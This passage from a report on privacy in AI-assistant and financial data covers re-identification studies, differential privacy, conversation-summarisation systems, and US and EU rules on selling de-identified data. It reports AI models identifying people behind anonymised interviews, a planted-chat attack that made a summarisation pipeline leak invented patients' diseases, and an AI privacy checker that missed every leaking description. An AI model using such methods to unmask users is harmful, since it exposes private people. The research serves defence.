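The study did not identify anyone by name. If a service has a million users and half are women, correctly guessing that a log's author is a woman still leaves 500,000 possible authors. The guess becomes one more quasi-identifier. It can harm someone even without revealing their name if the log is still attached to an account, because the operator could use the guess to decide which ads or loan offers that person sees. A wrong guess could make someone miss an offer.

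### When a model can search the web

Wen and Li (2026), in *AGENTDOXX*, tested whether AI models could identify the actual person behind an interview. Real interviews rarely come with the interviewee's verified identity, so they built 822 artificial ones from public information about real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit. Each interview consists of eight questions about using AI at work, answered in about 800 words. The researchers removed names and other direct identifiers. Human judges could not tell these interviews from real ones.

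The study compared 15 set-ups of AI models, most with web search. The five best included the right person among their answers for 47.0% to 48.3% of the interviews. Search helped, but three models with public weights identified 15% to 28% without it, using what they learned in training. Anyone can run these models on their own computers, so a company cannot rely on an AI provider to block searches.

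A set-up could offer several names for one interview, so many of its answers were wrong. For the six strongest set-ups with search, 18% to 45% of the names were correct. Of the answers they labelled as high confidence, 89% to 97% were correct. An intruder can use those labels to discard most of the wrong names, but one who ignores them may attribute private remarks to the wrong person.

The study gives running times but no prices. With its reasoning turned off, GPT-5.6 Terra took an average of 13 seconds per interview and identified the right person in 38.9% of interviews. The five best performers took between 41 and 258 seconds per interview. At 13 seconds each, checking the logs of 50,000 users one after another would take about a week.

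Wen and Li tested six defences on 143 interviews. They chose these from interviews that at least one set-up had solved, so the success rate without a defence is higher than in the full set.

| Defence | Average success rate | Characters changed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.1% | 0 |
| Masking names, places and organisations | 62.0% | 0.42% |
| Masking, then paraphrasing | 45.9% | 1.50% |
| Paraphrasing passages that a specially trained model marks as revealing | 48.4% | 0.91% |
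| Removing those passages | 35.1% | 2.64% |
| Replacing true details with false ones | 34.2% | 0.85% |
| Instructing the AI model not to identify anyone | 21.6% | Not applicable |

Masking is the usual way to clean text, but at least one set-up still identified 85.3% of the people in masked text. False details worked better, though some models treated the contradictions as transcription errors. False details would also spoil decision data for a buyer, who needs the real income and choice. Identification succeeded least often with the instruction, but an intruder would leave it out. Even with the instruction, models that declined to name anyone had often found the name during their search.

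Most users of a money assistant would be identified less often than these rates suggest, because Wen and Li chose people with public web pages. Their results also varied with how public a person's work was. When only high-confidence answers are counted, the set-ups identified 51% of professors on average but 6% of actors, whose credits overlap with those of many colleagues. In a separate test on 1,250 real interviews that Anthropic had published without names, repeated searches returned the same person for 43 interviews, or 3.4%, but nobody has confirmed those matches.

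A stranger with a search engine would have trouble identifying Dana because her medical leave and savings aren't on the web, but her manager would recognize her without searching. Companies should therefore test whether people who know a user can identify that user's records, as well as whether strangers can. A user's full chat history is also much longer than an 800-word interview, so it gives both groups more details to identify the user by.

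### A test before release

A company should test a dataset in the exact form the recipient will get before calling it anonymous. The d'Entremont study is a useful model because Google's staff verified the suspected matches. The researchers tested search data that EU law requires Google to share with competitors, after Google had applied the anonymisation measures set by the European Commission. They picked 98,501 real people, mainly from public events, built profiles of them from public sources and looked for their searches in the data.

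The researchers identified 0.094% of their targets, or about 93 people, taking an average of three hours and €105 for each. That cost alone wouldn't deter an intruder. The rate was below the 0.47% limit they had set in advance, although one region exceeded it. D'Entremont and colleagues considered the risk of naming a searcher insignificant only if there were also strict controls on the companies that receive the data. They also warned that searches can still contain information about other people.

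One method calculates risk by multiplying the chance that someone tries to identify people by the chance that the attempt succeeds. If there is a 10% chance of an attempt and a 5% chance that it identifies a given person, the risk to that person is 0.5%. A company that sells to many buyers should assume that someone will try. The EDPB warns against relying on a buyer's lack of motivation and says contract terms can only complement technical protection.

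A company can combine the EDPB's criteria with this kind of trial:

| Test | What the company does | Result that should fail |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiers | Searches every field, message and attachment for names, contact details, account numbers and user codes | Any direct identifier remains, or a code that a recipient could trace to a person, such as a hashed email address |
| Isolation | Picks users at random and counts the rows that match one to ten facts about each | A user is the only match on facts that a shop, colleague or relative could know |
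| Linkage | Tries to match rows with data that recipients hold, could buy or could hire someone to search | Verified matches exceed a limit set in advance, overall or for any group |
| Inference | Makes one version of the dataset with a user's records and one without | Only the version with the records reveals something about that user that could affect them |
| Intruder trial | Asks testers with web search and current AI models, and people who know consenting users, to name them | Verified identifications exceed the same limit |

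The inference test separates facts about a person from facts about people in general by comparing versions of the dataset with and without that person's records. If both versions show that laboratory staff often think about quitting, a reader can guess that Dana might, but the guess doesn't depend on her data. If only the version with her records shows that she plans to leave in July, the dataset fails the test.

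A small trial can miss a real problem. If testers fail to identify any of 300 randomly chosen users, the true rate could still be about 1%, because the upper bound at 95% confidence is roughly three divided by the number of attempts. To rule out a rate above 0.47%, they would need about 640 attempts without a match. Even 0.47% of the start-up's 50,000 users would be 235 people. The limit in the Google study also assumed strict controls on recipients, so a company selling data without such controls needs a lower limit.

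Some people can be easy to identify even when the average risk is low. The EDPB says a dataset is anonymous only if the risk is insignificant for everyone in it, so a company should report test results separately for groups such as people with rare jobs or unusually long histories. If it cannot protect some records, it should remove them and test again.

By this standard, the 2015 card records would fail if the recipient were a retailer or anyone else with matching purchase records. The AGENTDOXX interviews would fail even after masking. The score of 0.86 for country would be a reason to test whether country, combined with other traits, leads to a name. The score alone would not make a dataset fail, because the model inferred a trait without finding a person.

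A company may still have obligations after its records pass the test. Under the EDPB's draft, the same file can be anonymous for a buyer and still be personal data for a company that kept the originals. In Europe, when such a company collects users' data, it must tell them who will receive it, even if the recipients cannot identify anyone.

The company should keep a record of its tests and repeat them when new data or better models become available. With web search, GPT-4.1 Mini, from April 2025, identified 42.0% of the people in Wen and Li's 143 interviews, while GPT-5.6 Terra, from July 2026, identified 95.1%. A dataset that passed in 2025 might therefore fail today, and a company cannot count on recovering the copies it has sold.

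## Producing aggregate figures that do not expose individuals

Aggregate data has no row for any single person, but it can reveal one person's finances. Suppose a budgeting service publishes the average savings of its users in each town. In November it has 11 users in Dana's town. In December she closes her account, the other 10 keep the same savings, and the service publishes a new average.

| Month | Users | Published average | Total (users × average) |
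|---|---|---|---|
| November | 11 | $20,100 | $221,100 |
| December | 10 | $20,700 | $207,000 |
| Difference | 1 | | $14,100 |

A neighbour who knows that Dana left can subtract one total from the other and learn that she had $14,100 in savings. This is a differencing attack. Rounding both averages to the nearest $100 would hide little, because the neighbour could still work out that she had between $13,050 and $15,150.

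### Minimum group sizes and query limits

Many services publish a figure only if it covers a minimum number of people, such as 10. This stops them from publishing one person's savings as an "average", but both averages above satisfy the rule. Raising the minimum to 100 wouldn't help, because exact averages for 101 users and then for the remaining 100 would still reveal the savings of the person who left. A larger group does make rounding more useful. With 101 users, rounding both averages to the nearest $100 would leave that person's savings uncertain by about $10,000 in either direction.

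Readers can sometimes work out a withheld figure from the published ones. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) gives the example of 100 conversations, of which 70% showed low frustration and 29% medium. Even if the company withholds the last category for being too small, readers can tell that the one remaining conversation showed high frustration. Anthropic counts this as a privacy harm only if it leads to a disclosure about an identifiable person, small group or organisation.

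Query limits help when customers can choose which groups to query, for example on a dashboard. The service can cap the number of queries and refuse any query whose group differs from an earlier one by only a few people. Under the second rule, it would have withheld the December average until more people had joined or left.

But customers can combine three or more answers, or compare answers, and checking each new query against every combination of old ones soon becomes impractical. In 2003 the computer scientists Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved that enough answers about different groups, if they are sufficiently accurate, let someone reconstruct nearly a whole dataset. A fixed set of tables, which the company can test together before release, is easier to protect than an open dashboard.

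### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can change a published result. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, give the standard definition. Let M be a procedure that takes a dataset and publishes a result with some randomness in it. Take any two datasets, x and x′, that differ in one record, and any set E of possible results. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

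Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

Changing one record can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. A smaller epsilon (ε) gives more privacy. When ε = 0.5 and δ = 0, the maximum multiplier is about 1.65. Suppose Dana's manager already knows what everyone else in the data spent, and thinks Dana is equally likely to have spent a little or a lot. After reading the published figure, the manager can be at most 62% sure of either.

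The Laplace mechanism is the simplest way to meet the definition. The company first works out the sensitivity, Δ, which is the furthest that one person can move the true figure. It then adds random noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and the density

e^(−|z|/b) ÷ 2b, with scale b = Δ ÷ ε

Changing one person's record shifts the peak by at most Δ. That changes the density at any result by a factor of at most e^(Δ/b), which equals e^ε. The scale b is also the average magnitude of the noise.

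Suppose the service wants to publish average monthly spending at epsilon 0.5. The number of users is public, so the two datasets in the definition have the same number of people and differ only in what one of them spent. The service clips spending at $5,000, counting anything higher as $5,000. Among 1,000 users, one person can then move the average by at most $5,000 ÷ 1,000 = $5, so the noise needs a scale of $5 ÷ 0.5 = $10.

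| Users | Most that one person can move the average | Noise scale | Range that contains the noise 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | $250 | $500 | ±$1,500 |
| 100 | $50 | $100 | ±$300 |
| 1,000 | $5 | $10 | ±$30 |
| 50,000 | $0.10 | $0.20 | ±$0.60 |

In a town with 1,000 users, a true average of $3,900 might come out as $3,908, which is still useful. In a town with 20 users, it could easily come out as $3,200 or $4,900, so the service should combine that town with its neighbours or publish nothing.

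Clipping also lowers the average, because a user who spent $12,000 counts as $5,000. But without a cap, one very rich user could move the average by any amount, and no fixed amount of noise would be enough to hide that user's spending. Raising the cap to $10,000 would reduce the distortion but double the noise. The service should choose the cap without looking at its users' actual spending, because a cap set to the highest real value would reveal that value.

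The noise also protects against subtraction. If one of the 1,000 users leaves, a neighbour can still multiply the averages from before and after by the number of users in each and subtract one total from the other. But multiplying the averages also multiplies the noise, so each total is off by about $10,000. The neighbour's estimate of that person's spending would be wrong by about $15,000 on average, while the true amount must be between $0 and $5,000. The public group sizes would still show that someone left.

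A company that adds noise to its aggregate figures should use a well-tested library to do it. In a simple home-made version, the way computers round decimal numbers can reveal the noise.

### Why 52 releases are different from one

Each release uses up some privacy. Under basic composition, the epsilons of separate releases about the same people add up. If the service publishes the average every week for a year, the total is 52 × 0.5 = 26. The multiplier is then e^26, or about 196 billion, so the guarantee no longer rules out a reader becoming practically certain of what Dana spent. More careful accounting would reduce the total only slightly here.

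Figures released with an epsilon of 26 may not have exposed anyone, because how much a reader learns depends on the data and on what the reader already knows. A reader who knows everyone else's spending and wants to find out whether Dana spent $0 or $5,000 would guess correctly 61% of the time from one release. If the underlying spending stayed the same all year, averaging the 52 releases would cancel most of the noise, and the reader would be right about 90% of the time.

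The service should set a limit on total privacy loss for the year and divide it among the releases. With a limit of 0.5 and 1,000 users, a single annual figure needs noise of scale $10, each quarterly figure needs $40, and each weekly figure needs $520, which would make the weekly figures almost useless. If the data hasn't changed, the service can repeat the old figure without further privacy loss, as long as it doesn't add fresh noise.

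Privacy losses don't add up across figures about different people. The service could publish averages for 50 towns on the same day at epsilon 0.5 each, and the total would stay at 0.5 because each user lives in only one town.

### How companies summarise conversations

A service can't take the average of Dana's conversation about quitting. To publish what people ask about, it has to turn free text into categories first. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how Anthropic does this:

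1. A model reads each conversation and writes a short answer to a question, such as what the user wanted. Its instructions tell it to leave out private information.
2. Software converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups similar answers into clusters.
3. The system drops clusters with too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. A second model reads a sample of answers from each remaining cluster and writes a title and description.
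5. Another model checks the descriptions and removes any cluster that contains private information.

Dana's question might become "decide whether savings are enough to leave a job" and end up in a cluster called "Plan finances before a career break". The first step should remove any mention of her husband and her medical leave.

Tamkin and colleagues measured how well this works on 5,000 conversations. About 10% of the raw conversations contained private information, compared with about 1.5% of the short answers and none of the cluster descriptions. The ratings came from an AI model that had been right 98% of the time on a separate test set. A description could pass if it narrowed the possibilities to a few thousand people. The team didn't use differential privacy because it is hard to apply to detailed written descriptions.

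Clio has other uses with weaker privacy protection. When Anthropic uses it to look for misuse of Claude, it skips the minimum cluster sizes and the final check, and authorised staff can trace results back to individual accounts. For published insights, *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* promises "a meaningful diversity of users" behind each one, but that phrase gives users no number to check.

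OpenAI used fixed categories instead of written descriptions. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) took one message from each of about 1.1 million sampled conversations. A tool removed identifying details, and five AI classifiers then assigned labels such as "Writing" or "Practical Guidance". No one on the research team read the messages. The study left out deleted conversations and users who had opted out of training, so Dana's training setting would also have affected whether her chats could be included.

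To analyze users' jobs and education, OpenAI used a secure environment that returned results only for groups of at least 100 users, according to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*.

Fixed labels are less likely to reveal private details, because a classifier can't output "hospital laboratory" if that isn't on its list. But they miss any use of ChatGPT that the list doesn't cover. Clio can discover unexpected topics, but only by having a model write new text about people's conversations.

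Both methods begin by trying to remove identifying details. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a different study with the same main title, acknowledges that life events and workplaces can remain in the text.

The intermediate steps can also create new personal data. In *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026), Microsoft had a model read all of a user's sampled conversations and write a short profile of that user before classifying each conversation. A company that makes such profiles has to protect them like the conversations and should delete them once it has the aggregate results.

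### How well the protections hold

In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested Clio against an attacker who adds their own chats to the data. They built a local copy rather than attacking Anthropic's live system, mixed invented medical chats into 1,000 real public ones, and tried to find out each invented patient's disease from the published descriptions. The attacker knew the patient's age, gender and one symptom.

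The attack gave an answer for 17 to 65 of 100 patients, depending on which models ran the copy, and nearly every answer was correct. The lowest figure was for Claude models, which Clio's instructions were written for. Larger datasets gave more protection. When the attacker knew five symptoms and the copy used Claude models, the attack found the disease in 26% of cases among 1,000 chats, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000.

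In this test, the final privacy check flagged none of the 163 cluster descriptions, across all the models, that gave away a patient's disease. The checking model gave more than half of them a perfect score, with the explanation that they contained no names and that age, gender and symptoms were common information. However, someone who already knows the patient can combine those facts to recognize them and learn their disease.

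Anthropic has since given outsiders access to results from Clio, which it now calls Anthropic Insights. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which teams from Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluator METR each studied about 250,000 conversations. The teams received only aggregate results, and Anthropic's staff read every cluster description before the teams received it.

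Anthropic also gave a team at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from the results. The team identified nobody, but linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. In response, Anthropic plans to raise its minimum group sizes substantially.

The Imperial test assumed an outsider working only from published material. Anthropic considers planted chats impractical because the company doesn't reveal the sampling period until after a study, and the chats would have to get through random sampling and human review. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people who know them, could learn about a study in advance. The risk to any one user in a sample of 250,000 is probably very small. But the checking model's failure doesn't depend on how likely an attack is, so a company shouldn't rely on such a check for protection.

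Annamalai and colleagues also outline possible weaknesses in similar systems from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google, including a newer Google system called ATLAS, but they didn't test them.

Privacy protections can also hide mistakes. Anthropic found that a badly worded question could sort conversations into misleading categories, and that these errors were hard to catch because nobody could read the conversations behind them. The researchers could test their questions on public chats first, but some questions that worked there failed on real Claude conversations.

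### What differential privacy costs in accuracy

Liu and colleagues, at Google, built Urania as a differentially private alternative to Clio. It adds noise when it forms the clusters and counts their members. A model then picks up to five keywords from a set list for each sampled conversation, and Urania adds noise to the keyword counts. The model that writes each description receives only the most common keywords, not the conversations themselves. The privacy guarantee therefore holds even if a model fails to follow its instructions about private information.

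The team compared Urania with a simplified version of Clio and measured how many of that version's topics Urania also found. Each total below is the sum of the epsilons for the clusters, their sizes, the keyword counts and the keyword list.

| Setting | Total epsilon | Topics found |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | No limit | 90.7% |
| Very low privacy | 17 | 72.3% |
| Low privacy | 14 | 46.1% |
| Medium privacy | 8 | 27.1% |
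| High privacy | 5 | 7.8% |

At the strictest setting, Urania lost more than nine-tenths of the topics, and the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the loosest setting to 300. A better keyword list raised the low-privacy result from 46.1% to 58.9%. An AI judge rated Urania's descriptions higher than the ordinary ones in 62% to 70% of comparisons, but both kinds averaged under 1.4 out of 5.

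Annamalai and colleagues also ran their attack on a version of Urania. At epsilon 25, only 15% to 51% of the attack's answers were correct, compared with 100% for Clio in the same test. At epsilon 50, the range was 58% to 100%. Even a very large epsilon can hinder a particular attack, though the researchers warn that values this large would probably be inadequate in practice.

Urania's privacy protection applies per conversation, not per person. If Dana had 20 conversations about quitting, the limit on what the results could reveal about them together would be up to 20 times weaker.

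OpenAI has applied differential privacy to simple counts, which lose much less accuracy. Its Signals data reports the share of ChatGPT messages on each topic, broken down by age group, US state and similar categories. According to the documentation, version 1.0 used an epsilon of 2 and a delta of 1 divided by the number of messages in the period. One message could count in up to 21 sets of statistics, with a weight of at most 1.5 in each. This gave a sensitivity of 1.5 × √21, or about 6.87, and OpenAI added Gaussian noise.

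This guarantee also covers only one message at a time, which is narrower than OpenAI's launch report suggests when it describes differential privacy as a way to "guarantee that the underlying data cannot be reverse-engineered" (OpenAI, 2026). For a user with 30 messages in a month, the epsilon for all of them together could be as high as 60.

Dana's messages are safe mainly because OpenAI almost certainly never sampled them. OpenAI analyses 100,000 messages a month, and Chatterji and colleagues counted about 2.6 billion a day in June 2025, so a particular message has about a 1 in 790,000 chance of being sampled. OpenAI's formula allows less noise when it samples fewer messages. At that rate, the noise alone would give a sampled message an epsilon of about 15.

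The settings may have changed since February. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) published a newer edition, *OpenAI Signals v3.0*, and OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) now covers messages up to September. If a new edition recalculates old months with fresh noise, the epsilons for those months add up across editions.

A buyer or user needs to know three things to judge a company's claim that it uses differential privacy: the value of epsilon, what counts as one record and how many releases that value covers. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), written for NIST, the US standards agency, gives advice on judging such claims. It includes the example of a software vendor who promises that re-identification will be impossible, but no value of epsilon above zero supports that promise.

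### Synthetic data

A company can also train a model on real records and use it to generate invented ones. The resulting file might contain 50,000 invented users whose incomes and spending roughly follow the real users' patterns. The file is useful for testing software, and no row is supposed to describe a real person.

But a generator of synthetic records may copy unusual real ones. If Dana is the only real user who works in a hospital laboratory and has $14,100 in savings, a synthetic user with the same details could be a copy of Dana's record. Training the generator with differential privacy limits this risk, with the same arithmetic and loss of accuracy as for aggregate figures, especially for rare combinations of details. If the company doesn't use differential privacy, it should test synthetic records for re-identification as it would real ones.

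### Harms that aggregation cannot prevent

A figure about a small group can harm the group's members even if it hides each person's contribution. In the earlier example, all 12 users from Dana's laboratory had asked about quitting. Publishing a count of them at epsilon 0.5 requires adding noise of scale 2, because one person changes the count by one. If the published count were 10, the manager would still suspect most of the staff, including Dana. Anthropic treats such disclosures about small groups as a privacy harm, and gives the example of learning something sensitive about the members of a local religious congregation.

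Larger groups raise a different problem. Suppose accurate, differentially private figures show that people who return from medical leave often quit within a year. A lender could then charge everyone who recently took medical leave a higher rate. Dana would pay more even though she has decided to stay until July. Differential privacy would not help her, because the pattern barely depends on her data.

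Anthropic doesn't count patterns in large groups as a privacy harm, because its research is meant to find them. It says concerns about groups should be handled when each study is designed and approved. That is reasonable for a study of how people use AI, where nobody makes decisions about the people studied. But a lender does make such decisions, and more noise wouldn't protect Dana from them unless it also destroyed the pattern. Protecting her would require limits on which groups the company reports on and what the recipient may do with the results.

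## Deciding whether aggregated or anonymised decision data can be sold

A US company can legally sell totals and averages about its users' financial decisions if nobody could reasonably link the figures to a person or household. It can also sell records with one row per user, but the conditions are stricter, and most decision data probably wouldn't meet them. In the EU, whether a file counts as anonymous or as personal data can depend on who buys it.

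Suppose an assistant's operator wants to sell a file that contains this row about Dana:

| Code | Week | Question | Finances | Advice | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k7f2 | 30 November 2026 | Can I leave my hospital laboratory job in March? | Takes home $6,825 a month; $14,100 saved | Save six months' spending first | Stay until July |

The row has no name, address or account number, but Dana's manager would probably recognise her.

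### The tests in US law

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1008* (2024) defines personal information to include records of products or services "purchased, obtained, or considered", so a record of a credit card that a customer looked at and rejected counts. The definition excludes "deidentified" or "aggregate" information.

Information is de-identified if nobody can reasonably use it to infer something about a particular consumer or link it to them. The seller must also take reasonable measures to keep it that way, promise publicly not to re-identify it, and bind every recipient by contract to the same rules. The seller may attempt re-identification only to check its de-identification methods. A hedge fund that buys the data must therefore make the same public promise and put the same terms in its contract with anyone it resells to.

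Aggregate information describes a group, without individual identities, and must not be reasonably linkable to any consumer or household. A file of de-identified rows doesn't count as aggregate, however many rows it has. The law firm BCLP notes in *What Qualifies as Aggregate or De-Identified Information Under the CCPA?* (2020) that this test depends only on the data, whereas the test for de-identified data also depends on how the company holds it. A seller of aggregate figures doesn't need to make a public promise or sign a special contract. But combining people's data doesn't guarantee that the result qualifies as aggregate. CHHS's *Legal Framework*, which guides California's health agencies, warns that summarised data may still be identifiable.

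The state's privacy law doesn't cover data that meets either definition, so users have no right to opt out of its sale. *What does CCPA say about de-identified data?* (Cook, 2019) quotes a provision that preserves a business's ability to "sell, or disclose" it. California is stricter about medical records. It bans re-identifying de-identified patient data, with exceptions such as treatment and research (Justia, *2023 California Code*, 2023). For financial records, the buyer's duty not to re-identify the data comes mainly from a contract with the seller, and Dana isn't a party to it.

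The federal rules for financial institutions are looser. The eCFR's *Privacy of Consumer Financial Information (Regulation P)* (2011) excludes "aggregate information or blind data" without identifiers "such as account numbers, names, or addresses". Dana's row has none of these, so on a literal reading, a financial institution could sell it without offering an opt-out, and the limit on reuse wouldn't bind the buyer. But the same clause begins by excluding only information that "does not identify a consumer". On a stricter reading, the exclusion doesn't cover the row if it is enough to identify Dana. Regulators first wrote the blind data example in 2000, years before the AOL searches showed how much a file without names can reveal, and the example includes no method for deciding whether data identifies someone.

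Regulation P also helps decide whether free users are customers. One of its examples is a person who gives a company the information needed to gather all of their online accounts on the company's website, and the example doesn't mention a fee.

A careful seller would meet California's test even when selling a row of blind data, to avoid a dispute over whether California's law applies. That law exempts information that the federal Act covers, and the federal rules exclude blind data, so a seller might argue that neither applies to the row. But if the federal rules don't cover the row, California's exemption probably doesn't either. The seller could answer that it collected the original data under the federal Act.

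The FTC set out a three-part test in its 2012 report, *Protecting Consumer Privacy in an Era of Rapid Change*. A company should take reasonable measures to de-identify the data, commit publicly not to re-identify it, and bar recipients by contract from trying to. California's test closely resembles this one. The FTC also said a seller should monitor whether buyers keep to the contract and act if they don't. The FTC's test is guidance rather than a binding rule, but a company that falsely calls its data anonymous risks a deception case like the one the FTC brought against Avast.

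### The European test after EDPS v SRB

The GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous data. In September 2025 the EU Court of Justice decided a case about who must be unable to identify people for data to count as anonymous.

The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, took over the rescue of Banco Popular in 2017. It invited shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they deserved compensation. The Board replaced the commenters' names with codes, kept the key, and sent some of the comments to the consulting firm Deloitte. Several people complained that the Board's privacy notice hadn't mentioned Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, agreed, and the Board challenged its decision in court.

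The Court ruled that a person's opinion is information about that person, so Dana's remarks about her job would be information about her. It also ruled that coded data isn't automatically personal data for everyone, and a recipient with no reasonable means of identifying anyone may hold it as anonymous data. But the duty to tell people who will receive their data depends on whether the organisation that collects it can identify them, and the Board could identify every commenter. The Court was applying the privacy regulation for EU institutions, which defines personal data in the same way as the GDPR. It sent the case back to the lower court.

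An operator that sells coded rows must tell its users about the buyers and needs a legal basis for preparing and disclosing the data. The GDPR might not apply to an investment fund buying the data if it has no other records to match it with, but a bank that can match the salary and savings to its own customers would have to comply in full.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed writing a version of this approach into the GDPR. Under its proposal, information wouldn't be personal data for a company that can't reasonably identify the person, even if a later recipient could. In February 2026 the EDPB and the EDPS objected that the proposal went beyond the Court's ruling and would weaken protection. A seller can't rely on the proposal unless Parliament and the Council adopt it.

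| Test | What the data must be | What the seller must do | What the buyer must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, de-identified | Not reasonably linkable to a person, or usable to infer things about one | Protect it, promise not to re-identify it, bind buyers by contract | The same, including binding later buyers |
| California, aggregate | About a group, and not reasonably linkable to a person or household | Nothing further | Nothing further |
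| Gramm-Leach-Bliley | Free of information that identifies a consumer | Remove identifiers | Nothing further |
| FTC | Not reasonably linkable to a person or device | De-identify it, promise not to re-identify it, bind buyers and monitor them | Keep to the contract |
| GDPR | Anonymous for whoever holds it | Have a legal basis; tell users about recipients | Check whether it can identify anyone, and comply in full if it can |

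Dana's row might pass the Gramm-Leach-Bliley test. It would probably fail California's and the FTC's tests for de-identified data, because someone who knows a few facts about her could identify her. Under the GDPR, it remains personal data for the operator.

### What Yodlee sold

The best-documented sale of this kind was by Yodlee, and it involved transactions rather than conversations. Yodlee began in 1999 by helping banks show customers all their accounts in one place, and later connected accounts to apps such as PayPal. By 2020 it said it reached 25 million people and worked with more than 1,200 companies, according to InvestmentNews' *Lawmakers demand FTC investigate Envestnet Yodlee for selling consumer financial data*. Banks and apps paid for the software, and Fortune (2015) reported that Yodlee also sold data.

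The Wall Street Journal had revealed those sales in August 2015. According to IAPP's summary of its report, the buyers were investment firms, and the sales made up roughly 10% of Yodlee's 2014 revenue. The *Class Action Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2020), which PayPal user Deborah Wesch filed against Yodlee, puts total revenue that year at almost $100 million, so the data would have brought in roughly $10 million. The complaint also cites the Journal's figure that companies would pay up to $4 million a year for such data. Three clients paying that much would have exceeded Yodlee's estimated revenue from data sales.

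Yodlee disputed the report, saying that a few partners received a "small, scrubbed, de-identified, and dynamic sample of data" and that nobody received raw data. The company had hired Peter Swire, a privacy expert at Georgia Tech, to review its practices. Swire said Yodlee was doing what regulators had recommended to keep the data anonymous.

In January 2020, Senators Ron Wyden and Sherrod Brown and Representative Anna Eshoo asked the FTC to investigate Envestnet, Yodlee's parent company. They argued that people had no idea of the risks because Envestnet left it to banks and apps to mention the sales in their own terms or policies (Sen. Ron Wyden, *Wyden, Brown, Eshoo Urge FTC to Investigate Firm*). That summer, the law firm Proskauer (2020) noted that Envestnet's corporate filings described an ongoing FTC investigation.

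A month after the letter, Cox's *Leaked Document Shows How Big Companies Buy Credit Card Data* described a confidential Yodlee document from 2019. Each record gave the amount and date of a purchase, the merchant, and the merchant's city, state and ZIP code. It also included a code for the cardholder that stayed the same across purchases. Clients downloaded the records as large text files, with new transactions every day. The clients included the investment firm Point72 and the data companies 1010 Data and Second Measure.

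Yodlee's software removed names and email addresses and replaced strings of digits that looked like account, phone or Social Security numbers with "XXX". It also removed account details from entries containing words such as "PAYROLL". But it left the shop, the date and the code, the combination that made most people unique in the 2015 card study.

De Montjoye, who led that study, told Cox that the data seemed to be only pseudonymised. Nicholas Weaver, a computer security researcher at Berkeley, said that knowing one purchase could be enough to find the rest of a person's transactions. Swire had earlier said that the card study didn't apply to Yodlee's data. Cox described the leaked document to him and asked whether he still thought the protections were adequate, but Swire declined to comment.

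Nobody is known to have identified a person in Yodlee's files, and the experts saw a description of the process rather than the records. Yodlee said that it prohibited clients from re-identifying anyone and that leading experts had approved its methods. But it had told investors in 2015 that it "does not audit its customers" to check that they complied. That falls short of the monitoring the FTC had recommended in 2012.

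Yodlee has also sold its transaction data in aggregate form. Datarade's marketplace listing, *Envestnet*, offers both "row" and "aggregate" versions, delivered the next day. The transactions include payroll deposits and mortgage payments. According to the seller's profile on Datarade, the data comes from users who have consented and can be used for employment and income analysis, among other uses.

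### What the court decided about Yodlee

Wesch sued in August 2020. She had linked her bank to PayPal through a Yodlee login screen, and PayPal said in a notice that it used Yodlee to confirm bank details and check her balance and transactions as needed. She alleged that Yodlee then collected and sold her data without consent. Yodlee's privacy policy didn't cover people who used Yodlee through another company's app, and referred them to that company's policy.

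Yodlee answered that people knew they were giving it their bank details and that anonymised, aggregated data didn't invade anyone's privacy (Campanelli, *Envestnet, Yodlee file dismissal request in class action lawsuit*). In February 2021 the judge, Sallie Kim, dismissed the federal claims, with permission to amend them, but let claims for invasion of privacy, unjust enrichment, deception and phishing continue (Privacy World's *The Northern District of California Issues a Primer on How to Plead* (2021) goes through each one). At that stage a court asks whether the allegations would support a claim if they were true.

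The plaintiffs had more trouble once they needed evidence. By 2024 there were five plaintiffs, who wanted to represent everyone who had used Yodlee's account verification service. Kim refused in September. Song (2024) explains in *California Federal Court Denies Class Certification in Data Privacy Case* that there was no evidence Yodlee had collected transaction data from any of the five. They therefore lacked standing, which requires people who sue in federal court to have suffered a concrete harm themselves. Song's firm, Covington, represented Yodlee. At a hearing that September, Kim had called the idea of the stored data "creepy", according to Law360's *Clark v. Yodlee, Inc. et al*.

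The plaintiffs then argued that impersonating a bank and storing account information were violations in themselves, without proof of further harm (MLex's *Yodlee should be denied judgment in US fintech privacy case, plaintiffs argue* (2024)). In January 2025 Kim accepted this only in part. Her summary judgment, a ruling on claims that don't need a trial, had these results, according to Covington's blog, Inside Class Actions:

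| Issue | Result |
|---|---|
| Two plaintiffs who first used the service after suing | No standing for any claim |
| Unjust enrichment | Failed: no evidence that Yodlee collected the other three plaintiffs' transactions, or wrongfully used data from the verification service for its own benefit |
| Phishing | Failed: no evidence that the alleged violation had any adverse effect on the plaintiffs |
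| Invasion of privacy | A jury could decide only whether storing the three plaintiffs' bank logins violated their privacy |

Dinzeo (2025) reported in *US judge narrows PayPal users' privacy lawsuit against Yodlee over data harvesting* that only the claim about stored logins survived.

Kim didn't decide whether Yodlee's files were anonymous, whether the company could lawfully sell them, or whether a notice in another company's privacy policy was enough, so a seller can't cite the ruling as approval for selling such data. The case was still open in March 2025, when Kim (2025) ruled on how much of the parties' filings the public could read in *Order on Additional Motions to Seal*. It is unclear how the last claim ended. Envestnet sold Yodlee to the private equity firm STG in September 2025, according to Codamail's *Financial Data Brokers*.

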